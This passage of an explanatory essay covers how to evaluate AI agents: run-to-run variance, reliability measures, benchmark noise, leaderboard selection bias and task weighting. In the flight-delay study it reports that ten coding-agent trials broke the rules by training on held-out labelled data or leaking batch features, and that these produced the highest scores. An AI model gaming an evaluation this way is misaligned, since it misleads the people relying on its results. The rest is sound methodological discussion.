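### How consistent agents are

*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* measured success at least once and success every time for a document-search agent in commercial use at Adobe. The agent attempted each of 739 questions ten times and found the reference page in 61.5% of trials. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions and in all ten trials for 50.9%.

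This agent resembles the steady agent much more than the erratic one, although the study presents the gap of 18.5 percentage points as considerable. If every question had a success rate of 61.5%, the agent would have found the page at least once for nearly all of them and in all ten trials for fewer than 1%. Instead, 81.5% of the questions had the same result in all ten trials. On the others, the agent found the page in about 57% of trials.

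Success here means that the agent retrieved the reference page, whether or not it answered correctly. An agent can find the answer on a different page, or retrieve the reference page and still misreport the answer. GPT-4o compared the answers themselves, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. It judged about a quarter of all pairs to differ in substance. In 185 pairs, the agent had followed the same retrieval steps both times but made contradictory factual claims. In one pair, for example, it answered once that users cannot reset a production sandbox (an isolated copy of the software) and once that they can, with caution.

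More recent agents show similar gaps on harder work. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, requires every decision in a trial to be correct. On a group of 48 tasks labelled "go", GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% at least once in three trials and 31% all three times. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 48% and 29%. Neither agent ever solved any of the 18 tasks labelled "divert", which shows that a small gap can mean an agent always fails. GPT-6 Astra had no gap on the tasks labelled "stop", so it solved each of those tasks either in all three trials or in none.

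Models still get some easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. Such scores depend heavily on how many times each question is repeated. A model that answers each question correctly 99.9% of the time would score 99% if it had to be right 10 times in a row, and 90% if it had to be right 100 times.

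### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure consistency separately from success. It borrows four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher values better.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
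| Consistency | Outcome | How far each task's success rate is from one half |
| | Types of action | Similarity of the mix of actions in different trials |
| | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequences of actions |
| | Resources | Stability of cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data and tools change format, relative to normal |
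| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success had higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared error of the confidence |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity when the agent breaks a rule |

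The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate, because Rabanser and colleagues worry that an average would hide rare disasters.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Each agent attempted each task five times. Reasoning models ran at their default settings and the others at temperature 0. The researchers also reworded every instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing.

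Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and almost none on GAIA. Agents recovered well from tool failures, but several did noticeably worse when an instruction was rephrased. They tended to choose the same types of action in each trial but in a different order. Calibration improved in recent models, but on GAIA they didn't get better at recognising which tasks they had failed. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, published by the same Princeton group, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model. It adds that an agent can be reliable on open-ended research and unreliable in customer service, or the reverse, so a reliability score from one benchmark may not apply to another.

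The finding about outcome consistency needs care because of how the researchers calculate it. An agent with an observed success rate of $\hat{p}$ on a task gets

$$1 - 4\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$$

for that task, and its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. It is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on each task and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time on all of them. Like the plug-in estimate of pass^k, it is too high when there are few trials. An agent that succeeds on every task with probability 0.5 should score 0, but with five trials per task it scores 0.20 on average.

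Outcome consistency also depends on how capable the agent is, although Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 10% of trials on every task scores 0.64, ignoring the bias. If its success rate rises to 50%, it scores 0, and at 90% it scores 0.64 again. An agent that goes from nearly always failing to sometimes succeeding will look less consistent, even though it has become more useful.

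This could partly explain a surprising result from Rabanser and colleagues, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. But a weak model that fails the hard tasks every time also gets a high consistency score, and they suggest this as the reason some models are highly consistent on GAIA's harder tasks. Comparing pass^k between models with about the same pass@1 would help to separate the two explanations.

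They acknowledge that their results may also be too favourable, because temperature 0 removes most of the sampling noise and agents may need a higher temperature to perform best. The study used one scaffold per benchmark, and 26 tasks are too few to measure small differences between models.

### Whether consistency has value of its own

If the value of an agent's work is just the sum of what each result is worth, consistency adds nothing. The steady and erratic agents both succeed in half their trials, so a company that gives them the same thousand tasks and earns the same amount from each success can expect the same total from both. Anyone who prefers the steady agent needs a reason to think the value of one result depends on the others.

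The ability to plan is one such reason. Rabanser and colleagues point out that developers can debug a fixed set of failures, or keep the agent away from those tasks, but can't do so when different tasks fail each time. Suppose a success earns $10, a failure costs $10, and an employee can do any task for a net gain of $2. Both agents earn nothing on average if they do all the work. After a trial period, though, the company knows which half of the tasks the steady agent can solve, and it gives the rest to the employee. It then earns

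$$0.5 \times \$10 + 0.5 \times \$2 = \$6$$

per task. The erratic agent earns nothing on any kind of task, so the employee should do them all, for $2 each. Consistency is worth $4 per task here, entirely because it lets the company assign the work better. The advantage disappears if the tasks never recur and nobody can tell in advance which ones the agent will solve.

Equal treatment is harder to reduce to money. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves the same refund request in three attempts out of five. Customers who compare notes may complain or sue, and an evaluator can put a price on those consequences. But someone might also think it unfair to treat identical cases differently even if no customer ever finds out. Expected-utility theory can include this view by applying the utility function to a whole history of trials and giving a lower value to histories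 with unequal treatment. This resembles the defence of the theory that adds "regret" to the outcomes in Allais's example, and that kind of defence risks making any preference fit the theory. Adding unequal treatment is easier to justify, because anyone can check the records to see whether two identical requests got different answers.

Still, few people would want consistency regardless of the results. If all five customers were entitled to refunds, an agent could raise its outcome consistency from 0.04 to 1 by refusing all five instead of two, but three more people would lose their money.

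Consistency measures also ignore how bad each failure is. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, most failures of AI agents are benign but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that each complete 80% of their file-management tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. If their success rates also match on every task, they have the same pass^k. The combined safety score distinguishes them because it is an expected score that includes severity. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. But the severity weights run only from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for the worst, so four misplaced files would count as much as one deletion of shared documents if the judge gave them the lowest and highest weights.

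The value of succeeding every time depends on who deals with the failures. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures can be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone. A person who reviews the work reduces the expected utility lost to failures. This argument supports a large penalty for unreviewed errors, and a large enough penalty already favours agents that rarely fail, without a separate bonus for consistency.

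For some work, variation is an advantage. A perfectly consistent brainstorming tool gives the same ideas every time, so asking it again is useless. A writer who asks three times and keeps the best idea should choose a tool by the expected score of the best of its three answers, and will often do better with a tool whose answers vary.

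## How single-run scores differ from repeated measurement

Suppose agents A and B each attempt 100 independent tasks once. A scores 0.60 on every task, so its total is always 60. B passes each task with probability 0.65, so its total averages 65 with a standard deviation of 4.8. B has the higher expected score, but in a single run it scores lower than A about 12% of the time and ties about 5% of the time. Over five runs of each agent, the chance that B's combined total is lower than A's falls below 1%.

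A's score never varies in this example, which makes a wrong ranking less likely. If A instead passed each task with probability 0.60, both totals would vary, and B would score below A in about 21% of single-run comparisons. On a real benchmark, the risk of ranking two agents wrongly depends on how much their scores vary from run to run and how far apart their expected scores are, and an evaluator can't observe either by running each agent once.

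### Ten runs on SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published a large study of how scores vary between runs. They ran three open models with each of two scaffolds, at temperature 0 and at the temperature each model's developers suggest. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. The scaffolds were their own minimal one and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials.

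Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym, for example, averaged 23.9%, but its single-run scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A range tends to widen as runs are added, so the standard deviation is a better guide to how far one run is likely to be from the average. The table gives each configuration's average score and the standard deviation across its runs.

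| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, minimal | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, minimal | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, minimal | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread for any of the six combinations, so a single run was no more reliable than at the suggested setting. The spread increased for four combinations, but this may be chance, because a standard deviation calculated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter.

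At the suggested temperatures, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 are half a point apart on R2E-Gym. If their scores roughly follow a normal distribution, DeepSWE-preview would score higher in about 41% of comparisons that use one run of each. On the minimal scaffold, they are 32 points apart, and chance variation could not plausibly reverse their order.

Results on individual tasks varied far more than the totals. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%, so five trials would give mixed results on about 37% of the tasks. For Devstral-2 on the minimal scaffold, the figures were 76.2% and 49.1%. The total changes by only a point or two because lucky passes on some tasks offset unlucky failures on others. (The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst case, but according to its results section that is the largest gain from pass@1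 to pass@5.)

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent, given the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36 runs, or 18,000 trials, per agent. These figures account for trial noise on the 500 tasks but not for the choice of tasks, so a claim about coding in general would need more evidence.

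Many published improvements are about 2 or 3 points and come from one run of each agent. If two equally good agents have scores that vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they would differ by at least 2 points in about 35% of such comparisons. So a developer who tests several useless changes once each will probably find one that seems to help.

### Fifty-two trials of one task

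A team that wants a single job done can't average out luck over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied this in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) by giving coding agents the same job hundreds of times. The job was to improve a program that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agent could train on 100,000 flights from 2005 and check its progress on 100,000 flights from 2006. The researchers scored the finished program on a million 2006 flights that the agent never saw. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The original program scored 0.7148.

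The main experiment combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran 52 trials of each of the six resulting agents. Among trials that followed the task's rules, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation between trials of the same agent was 0.0107. Rerunning the same agent therefore changed the score by more than switching to another agent typically did. Scoring noise was only about 0.0005, so nearly all of the variation came from differences in the programs the agents wrote.

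With three trials of each agent, a comparison of two scaffolds on the same model would favour the weaker one 28% to 44% of the time, depending on the pair. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that detecting the largest gap between scaffolds would take 113 trials of each agent on GLM-5.3 Flash, 66 on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and 39 on GLM-5.3, a larger model that they tested in another 156 trials. Smaller gaps would take far more trials, and by the same formula, detecting pi's 0.0015 lead over Hermes on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash would take roughly 1,000 of each.

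The experiment could still detect larger effects. Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0091, which was 7.1 standard errors above 0. About 21 trials of each model would usually be enough to detect a gain of that size. But a team that tried each model once would see the smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, score higher 28% of the time.

Ten of the 312 trials in the main experiment broke the rules. In five, the agent added the labelled 2006 flights to its training data, though it was allowed to use them only for checking. In the other five, the program calculated features from the whole batch of flights it was scoring, so each prediction depended on the other flights. The seven highest scores came from these ten trials. Excluding all ten trials lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changes the spread between the agents' averages.

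Counting the rule-breaking trials also changes the order of the scaffolds on GLM-5.3 Flash. OpenCode leads Hermes by 0.7400 to 0.7379 if only the trials that followed the rules count, but Hermes leads by 0.7427 to 0.7417 if all trials count. Neither lead is large enough to mean much, but more trials can't settle a ranking until the evaluator decides how to score trials that break the rules. A team that kept the highest-scoring program would probably pick one that had broken the rules.

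Making several attempts was more useful for getting a good program than for ranking agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what would happen if a team rejected any attempts that broke the rules and kept the one that scored best on the 100,000 checking flights. The median score on the hidden flights was 0.0081 higher with three attempts than with one, and 0.0136 higher with ten. Most of the benefit was protection against a bad result. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of the kept program's score by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076. At list prices, three attempts cost about $2 and ten about $8, not counting the work of checking for broken rules.

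But much of the improvement was specific to 2006. On a million flights from 2007, the programs kept only about a third of their average gain over the original, and the benefit of choosing the best of three shrank to 0.0022. The spread between trials of the same agent also fell, to 0.0060, but was still larger than the 0.0021 spread between the agents' averages.

All these figures come from one task. If a benchmark had 100 independent tasks, each as noisy as this one, the standard deviation of a run's average would be only a tenth as large. The results can therefore help someone choose an agent for a particular job, but they don't show how many runs a large benchmark needs, as the study notes.

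### How much of the variation comes from repetition

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, October 2026) compared the effect of repeating a trial with the effect of changing the agent's settings. It tested coding agents on four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate a galaxy's redshift, which is related to its distance. Each task came with a published specialist model, which the agent had to find and operate. The researchers varied how much information the agent received, how it used written reasoning, how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer, its time limit and the size of its language model. Each of the 432 resulting configurations attempted every task five times.

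In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished a task in some of its five trials but not in others. On the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the language model, the score was the share of the gap between them that the agent closed. Among completed trials that cleared a minimum score, differences between configurations accounted for 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated trials of the same configuration accounted for the other 53.9%. Including the completed trials below the minimum raises the share from repetition to 60.6%. Neither figure counts the trials that never finished.

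Averaging five trials of each configuration divides the variance from repetition by five, which raises the share of score variance due to differences between configurations from 46.1% to 81%. This fits the researchers' finding that about five trials are enough, on average, to tell configurations apart. Each configuration's average score was still uncertain after five trials.

The 53.9% figure would probably be higher on a leaderboard. The configurations ranged from a small model with five minutes and no help to a large model with 20 minutes and full instructions. Agents at the top of a leaderboard are usually much closer together, so the same amount of trial noise would account for a larger share of the differences between their scores.

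### Noisy and stable benchmarks

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe their *GameWorld* benchmark, which has 170 tasks in 34 browser games, as stable. They ran four agents, built on two Qwen models, through the whole benchmark ten times. Across the ten runs, the standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.4 points for success rate and 0.5 to 1.1 points for average progress towards the goal.

In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. To save time, they cut OSWorld, a benchmark for such agents, from 295 tasks to 50. A GPT-6 Astra agent set to low reasoning effort averaged 90.8% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. On 48 of the 50 tasks, it got the same score in all five runs.

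These standard deviations are about as large as those Bjarnason and colleagues call substantial. The difference is partly in how the noise is described and partly in how it arises. If trials are independent, multiplying the variance of the run scores by the number of tasks gives a rough estimate of the average within-task variance.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard deviation between runs | Average within-task variance |
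|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.7 to 1.8 points | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| GameWorld, success rate | 170 | 0.7 to 1.4 points | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| OSWorld, reduced set | 50 | 1.8 points | 0.02 |

Results on a typical task generally varied less from trial to trial in GameWorld and OSWorld than in SWE-bench Verified, but those two benchmarks had fewer tasks to average over. If SWE-bench Verified had only 50 tasks like its current ones, its median standard deviation would rise from 1.5 points to 4.7.

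An agent's results on a task vary least when it almost always passes or almost always fails. GPT-6 Astra passed 42 of the 50 OSWorld tasks in every run and never fully passed six others, so only two had mixed results. The Qwen agents succeeded on about 13% of the GameWorld tasks, so they presumably failed most of them every time. If every agent always failed a benchmark, its scores would be perfectly stable but couldn't be used to rank the agents.

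Benchmark design also affects how much scores vary between runs. GameWorld pauses the game while the model is thinking, so a slow server can't make a character fall off a platform. It also reads progress directly from the game's internal data, which avoids errors from a language-model judge. Even so, scores varied much more in a few games, including Wordle and the puzzle game Hextris, than in the rest.

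The three benchmark studies used different agents, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the agents. Wiedmann and colleagues provide better evidence because they used the same configurations throughout. They found that 18% of configurations finished in some trials but not others when answering multiple-choice questions about astronomy, compared with 72% when predicting how RNA molecules fold. The task alone can therefore make a large difference to how consistently configurations finish.

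Even a small standard deviation between runs can change the ranking of agents whose scores are close. In the main GameWorld ranking, which appears to come from one run, the larger Qwen model made more average progress than the smaller one, with both raw mouse and keyboard controls and higher-level game commands. In the averages of ten runs, the smaller model was ahead in both cases, by 0.5 and 0.6 points. Those leads are also small enough to be chance, so the benchmark doesn't show which model makes more progress. Ouyang and colleagues warn against reading much into very small differences without repeated runs.

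On OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra's five runs scored between 87.6% and 91.6%. The scores of the 15 best configurations, which include models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Moonshot, all fall within that range. The next configuration scored 81.6%. A single run can therefore separate these 15 from the rest but can't establish their order.

GPT-6 Astra's results also show a limit of treating trials as independent. Four of its five runs had the same score, and the fifth was 4 points lower. Each task is worth 2 points, so both of the inconsistent tasks must have failed in the same run. If each task failed once in five runs independently, the two failures would fall in the same run a fifth of the time, so this may be chance, but a slow server or another temporary fault could also have affected both tasks.

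### Shifts that repetition can't remove

If the conditions of a test shift the score by $b$ points from what the evaluator wants to measure, and the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$, then the typical error after $n$ runs is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

If every score is shifted by 2 points and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5, the average score is typically off by 2.5 points after one run and 2.1 after ten. More runs cannot bring the error below 2.

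Anthropic measured a shift of this kind by changing only an agent's computing resources. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends how much memory and processing power each task should have. The software that manages the containers has two settings, the amount it guarantees and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's engineers had set both to the recommended amount, which left no room for brief spikes in memory use. Their scores didn't match the official leaderboard, which ran the tasks on a more lenient system. They then tested the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit.

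The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Fewer crashes explained only part of it. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of trials to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within noise because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The extra memory let agents solve tasks in ways that had previously been impossible.

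One task, for example, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some agents begin by installing many Python packages, and under a strict memory limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A strict limit favours the second approach, but both can work under a generous one. Testing two agents under the same limit is fairer than using different limits, but the winner may still depend on which limit the evaluator chose.

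The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. That is still about the same as the standard deviation between runs of a typical agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

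Time limits can have a similar effect. Wiedmann and colleagues found that extra time raised the average score of agents using the largest model but lowered it for agents using the small and medium models, even though more of those agents finished. An evaluator who gave every agent five minutes would therefore find a smaller gap between the models than one who gave 20, no matter how many times each evaluator repeated the test.

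Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks count. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the others were too difficult to set up. An agent that solves 70% of the 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on the missing 23, and repeating the 477 tasks can't narrow that range.

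Faulty tasks are a larger problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. If a task's tests reject every correct solution, an agent that solves it correctly fails every trial. Its score on that task never varies between runs, which makes the benchmark look more reliable than it is.

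### The best run and the top of the leaderboard

A developer who runs an agent several times and publishes the best score overstates what users can expect, because the highest score usually comes from a run in which the agent was lucky. The best of the ten runs of Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym scored 26.4%, 2.5 points above the average, and publishing that score would make an unchanged agent look as if it had improved.

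The top score on a leaderboard is overstated in the same way, even if every developer submits only one run. If several agents are equally good, the luckiest one ranks first. The average overstatement depends on how many runs or agents the top score was chosen from. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average overstatement is as follows.

| Runs of one agent, or equally good agents | Average overstatement of the top score |
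|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 3.4 points |

Real agents differ in ability, which reduces the problem. Suppose the true scores on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 3 points and trial noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. Real differences then make up $9/(9 + 2.25) = 80\%$ of the variance in observed scores. If both are normally distributed, an agent that scores 6 points above the average has an expected true score 4.8 points above it. Luck accounts for a larger share of the winner's lead when the top agents are closer together.

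The best agent may not rank first when each agent is run only once. If one agent's expected score is 1 point higher than that of nine equally matched rivals, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, the best agent ranks first only about 24% of the time. Averaging five runs per agent raises this to about 50%.

Taking the best trial on each task raises the score even more than taking the best whole run, because it combines lucky trials from different runs. On *SaaS-Bench*, taking the best of three trials per task raised partial-credit scores by about 8 points for the four models tested this way. The top three models on its leaderboard were within 0.7 points of each other, so a model scored on its best of three trials per task could easily rank above a better model scored on only one.

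A team can benefit from keeping the best of three flight-delay programs because it receives the chosen program itself. The researchers measured that program's quality on flights that had played no part in the choice. But someone who downloads an agent because of its best benchmark run doesn't receive that run's solutions. The agent starts again on new tasks, and chance affects its results again.

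A developer who tries ten prompts for an agent and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score may have found a better prompt, but that score still includes some luck. The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt with one set of runs and estimate its score with a fresh set. This removes the bias from luck in the first set, but checking whether the developer has tuned the agent too closely to the benchmark's tasks requires a test on new tasks.

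The size of these biases on current agent leaderboards is uncertain. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite earlier research that found little bias from repeated selection on the same test data in large machine-learning competitions. Those competitions typically had far more test examples than agent benchmarks have tasks, and agents' results vary between trials, so the bias could well be larger on agent benchmarks. The calculations above assume that developers report either every run or only the best one, but leaderboards rarely show which.

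### When one run is enough

Repeated runs can be expensive. Aggarwal and colleagues report that testing GPT-5.4 on one benchmark of long computer tasks cost about $4,000. At that price, the 36 runs needed to detect a 1-point gain on SWE-bench Verified would cost about $144,000 per agent. That money might be better spent on new tasks.

A single run is also enough to rank two agents correctly if the gap between their expected scores is large. The table gives the chance that the worse agent scores higher when both agents' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

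| True gap | One run each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32% | 15% |
| 2 points | 17% | 2% |
| 3 points | 8% | below 0.1% |
| 5 points | 1% | below 0.1% |

When two agents' expected scores differ by 10 points, one run of each almost never ranks them in the wrong order, and Bjarnason and colleagues agree that a single run may be enough in that case. These figures depend on having hundreds of tasks. On a benchmark of 50 tasks where single-run scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, one run of each agent would rank two agents 5 points apart in the wrong order about 23% of the time.

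The case for single runs also depends on how the evaluator will use the result. If the only goal is to choose between two agents, mistakes are most likely when the agents are nearly equal, and choosing the worse one then lowers the expected score only slightly. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, choosing the winner of one run each loses at most about 0.36 points of expected score on average, compared with always choosing the better agent. This maximum occurs when the true gap is about 1.6 points. A loss of that size would rarely justify the cost of nine more runs for a small company, but it means about 3,600 fewer successes for a company that gives an agent a million tasks a year, so further testing there might easily pay for itself.

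A researcher who claims that a new method adds 2 points can't use this defence, because readers will rely on the size of the gain as well as on which agent is ahead. A developer whose agent handles dangerous or irreversible work can't use it either, because one run gives little evidence about rare failures.

Evaluators can save money by running every agent once and repeating only those whose scores are close enough to affect a decision. They should then base the final comparison only on the new runs, because they used the first scores to choose which agents to repeat, and an agent chosen through luck will tend to score lower the second time. A good agent may still be excluded after an unlucky first run. Setting the cutoff several standard deviations below the leader's score reduces that risk but costs more, because more agents are repeated.

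## Weighting tasks and ordering agents

More runs can't settle which of two agents is better if each is better at a different kind of task. Suppose agent C fixes 90% of software bugs but completes only 30% of database migrations, while agent D fixes 70% of bugs and completes 60% of migrations. If bug fixes have a total weight of $w$ and migrations have the rest, the expected scores are

$$E[S_C] = 0.9w + 0.3(1-w), \qquad E[S_D] = 0.7w + 0.6(1-w).$$

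C leads if $w$ is above 0.6, and D leads if it is below. With equal weights, D leads by 0.65 to 0.60.

### Where the weights come from

Most benchmarks give every task the same weight, so whoever collects the tasks decides how much each kind of task counts. C ranks ahead of D on a benchmark with 400 bugs and 100 migrations, but behind D on one with 100 bugs and 400 migrations. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) call the choice of tasks the most important decision in building a benchmark, and warn that it can easily favour particular agents.

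Benchmarks also contain families of similar tasks. METR, a research non-profit, measured agents on 228 software tasks from 79 families. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares three ways to weight the tasks. If tasks are weighted equally, a family of nine tasks counts nine times as much as a family of one, whereas the two count the same if families are weighted equally. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so the larger family counts three times as much. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't follow from a theorem.

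Weights can instead reflect how often a kind of task comes up, how much a success is worth, or how hard the task is. The table uses a hypothetical company that has nine bugs for every migration and for which a finished migration is worth 20 times as much as a fixed bug. The difficulty of each kind of task is the two agents' average failure rate on that kind of task.

| Basis for the weights | Weight of bug fixes | Agent C | Agent D |
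|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both kinds | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Frequency | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Frequency times value | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Difficulty | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The third row is the right one for a company choosing an agent to do all this work. If a fraction $f_i$ of the company's tasks are of kind $i$, a success at one is worth $v_i$, and a failure is worth nothing, the expected gain per task is $\sum_i f_i v_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the agent's success rate on tasks of kind $i$. Weighting by frequency alone is enough only if all successes are worth the same.

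Both numbers are hard to get. Records of what people ask agents to do are a biased guide to frequency, because people stop asking for things that agents do badly. The wages an agent saves are a rough guide to value, but they leave out work that no one would have paid a person to do. A buyer can avoid some of these problems by testing agents on a sample of its own work. Epoch AI did this with six models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

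Weighting by difficulty helps separate strong agents, because easy tasks no longer dominate the average. But a hard task isn't necessarily a valuable one, and a difficulty measure based on failure rates depends on which agents are in the comparison. Suppose two more agents enter that complete every migration but fix no bugs. Bug fixes now look harder, so their weight rises to 0.69 and C overtakes D by 0.71 to 0.67, although neither has changed. This breaks the axiom that a new competitor shouldn't change the order of the others. Measuring difficulty by the time a skilled person needs avoids the problem.

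### All computable environments

An extreme choice is to include every task. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines an agent's intelligence as its expected performance over every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and the total reward can't exceed 1. The expected total reward for agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is $V_\mu^\pi$.

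There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $E$ is the set of environments. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

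Many hypotheses about an agent's surroundings will fit what it has observed so far, and by Occam's razor it should prefer the simplest. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards this preference on average, so simple environments have to count for more. They use complexity instead of difficulty because an environment with an intricate structure could still be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

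The formula gives specialists low scores. The chess computer Deep Blue would score almost nothing, since chess is one fairly complex environment among many. A crude program that learns which actions tend to bring rewards would score higher.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that no one can calculate $\Upsilon$. Finding a short program for an environment puts an upper limit on the environment's complexity, but no general method can establish that a shorter program doesn't exist. They reply that $\Upsilon$ is a definition, which practical tests can approximate, for instance by using a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already built a test of this sort, the C-Test, which asks people or machines to continue sequences of known complexity. One of the easier sequences is "a, d, g, j", which continues with m.

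The second objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in theoretical terms, the reference machine. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, and Legg and Hutter expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines. Ten bits is negligible for a string whose shortest program has a million bits, but the weights are powers of 2, so the same 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. If one machine gives two simple environments complexities of 3 and 5 bits, and another gives them 5 and 3, switching machines can reverse the ranking of an agent that excels only in the first environment and one that excels only in the second.

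Simplicity is also a poor guide to usefulness. An environment that contains Django's source code probably takes millions of bits to describe, so tasks like those on SWE-bench each get almost no weight. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that the formula may give too much weight to the simplest tasks. The formula seems most useful for showing that even a measure meant to cover everything needs weights.

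### Average, worst and best cases

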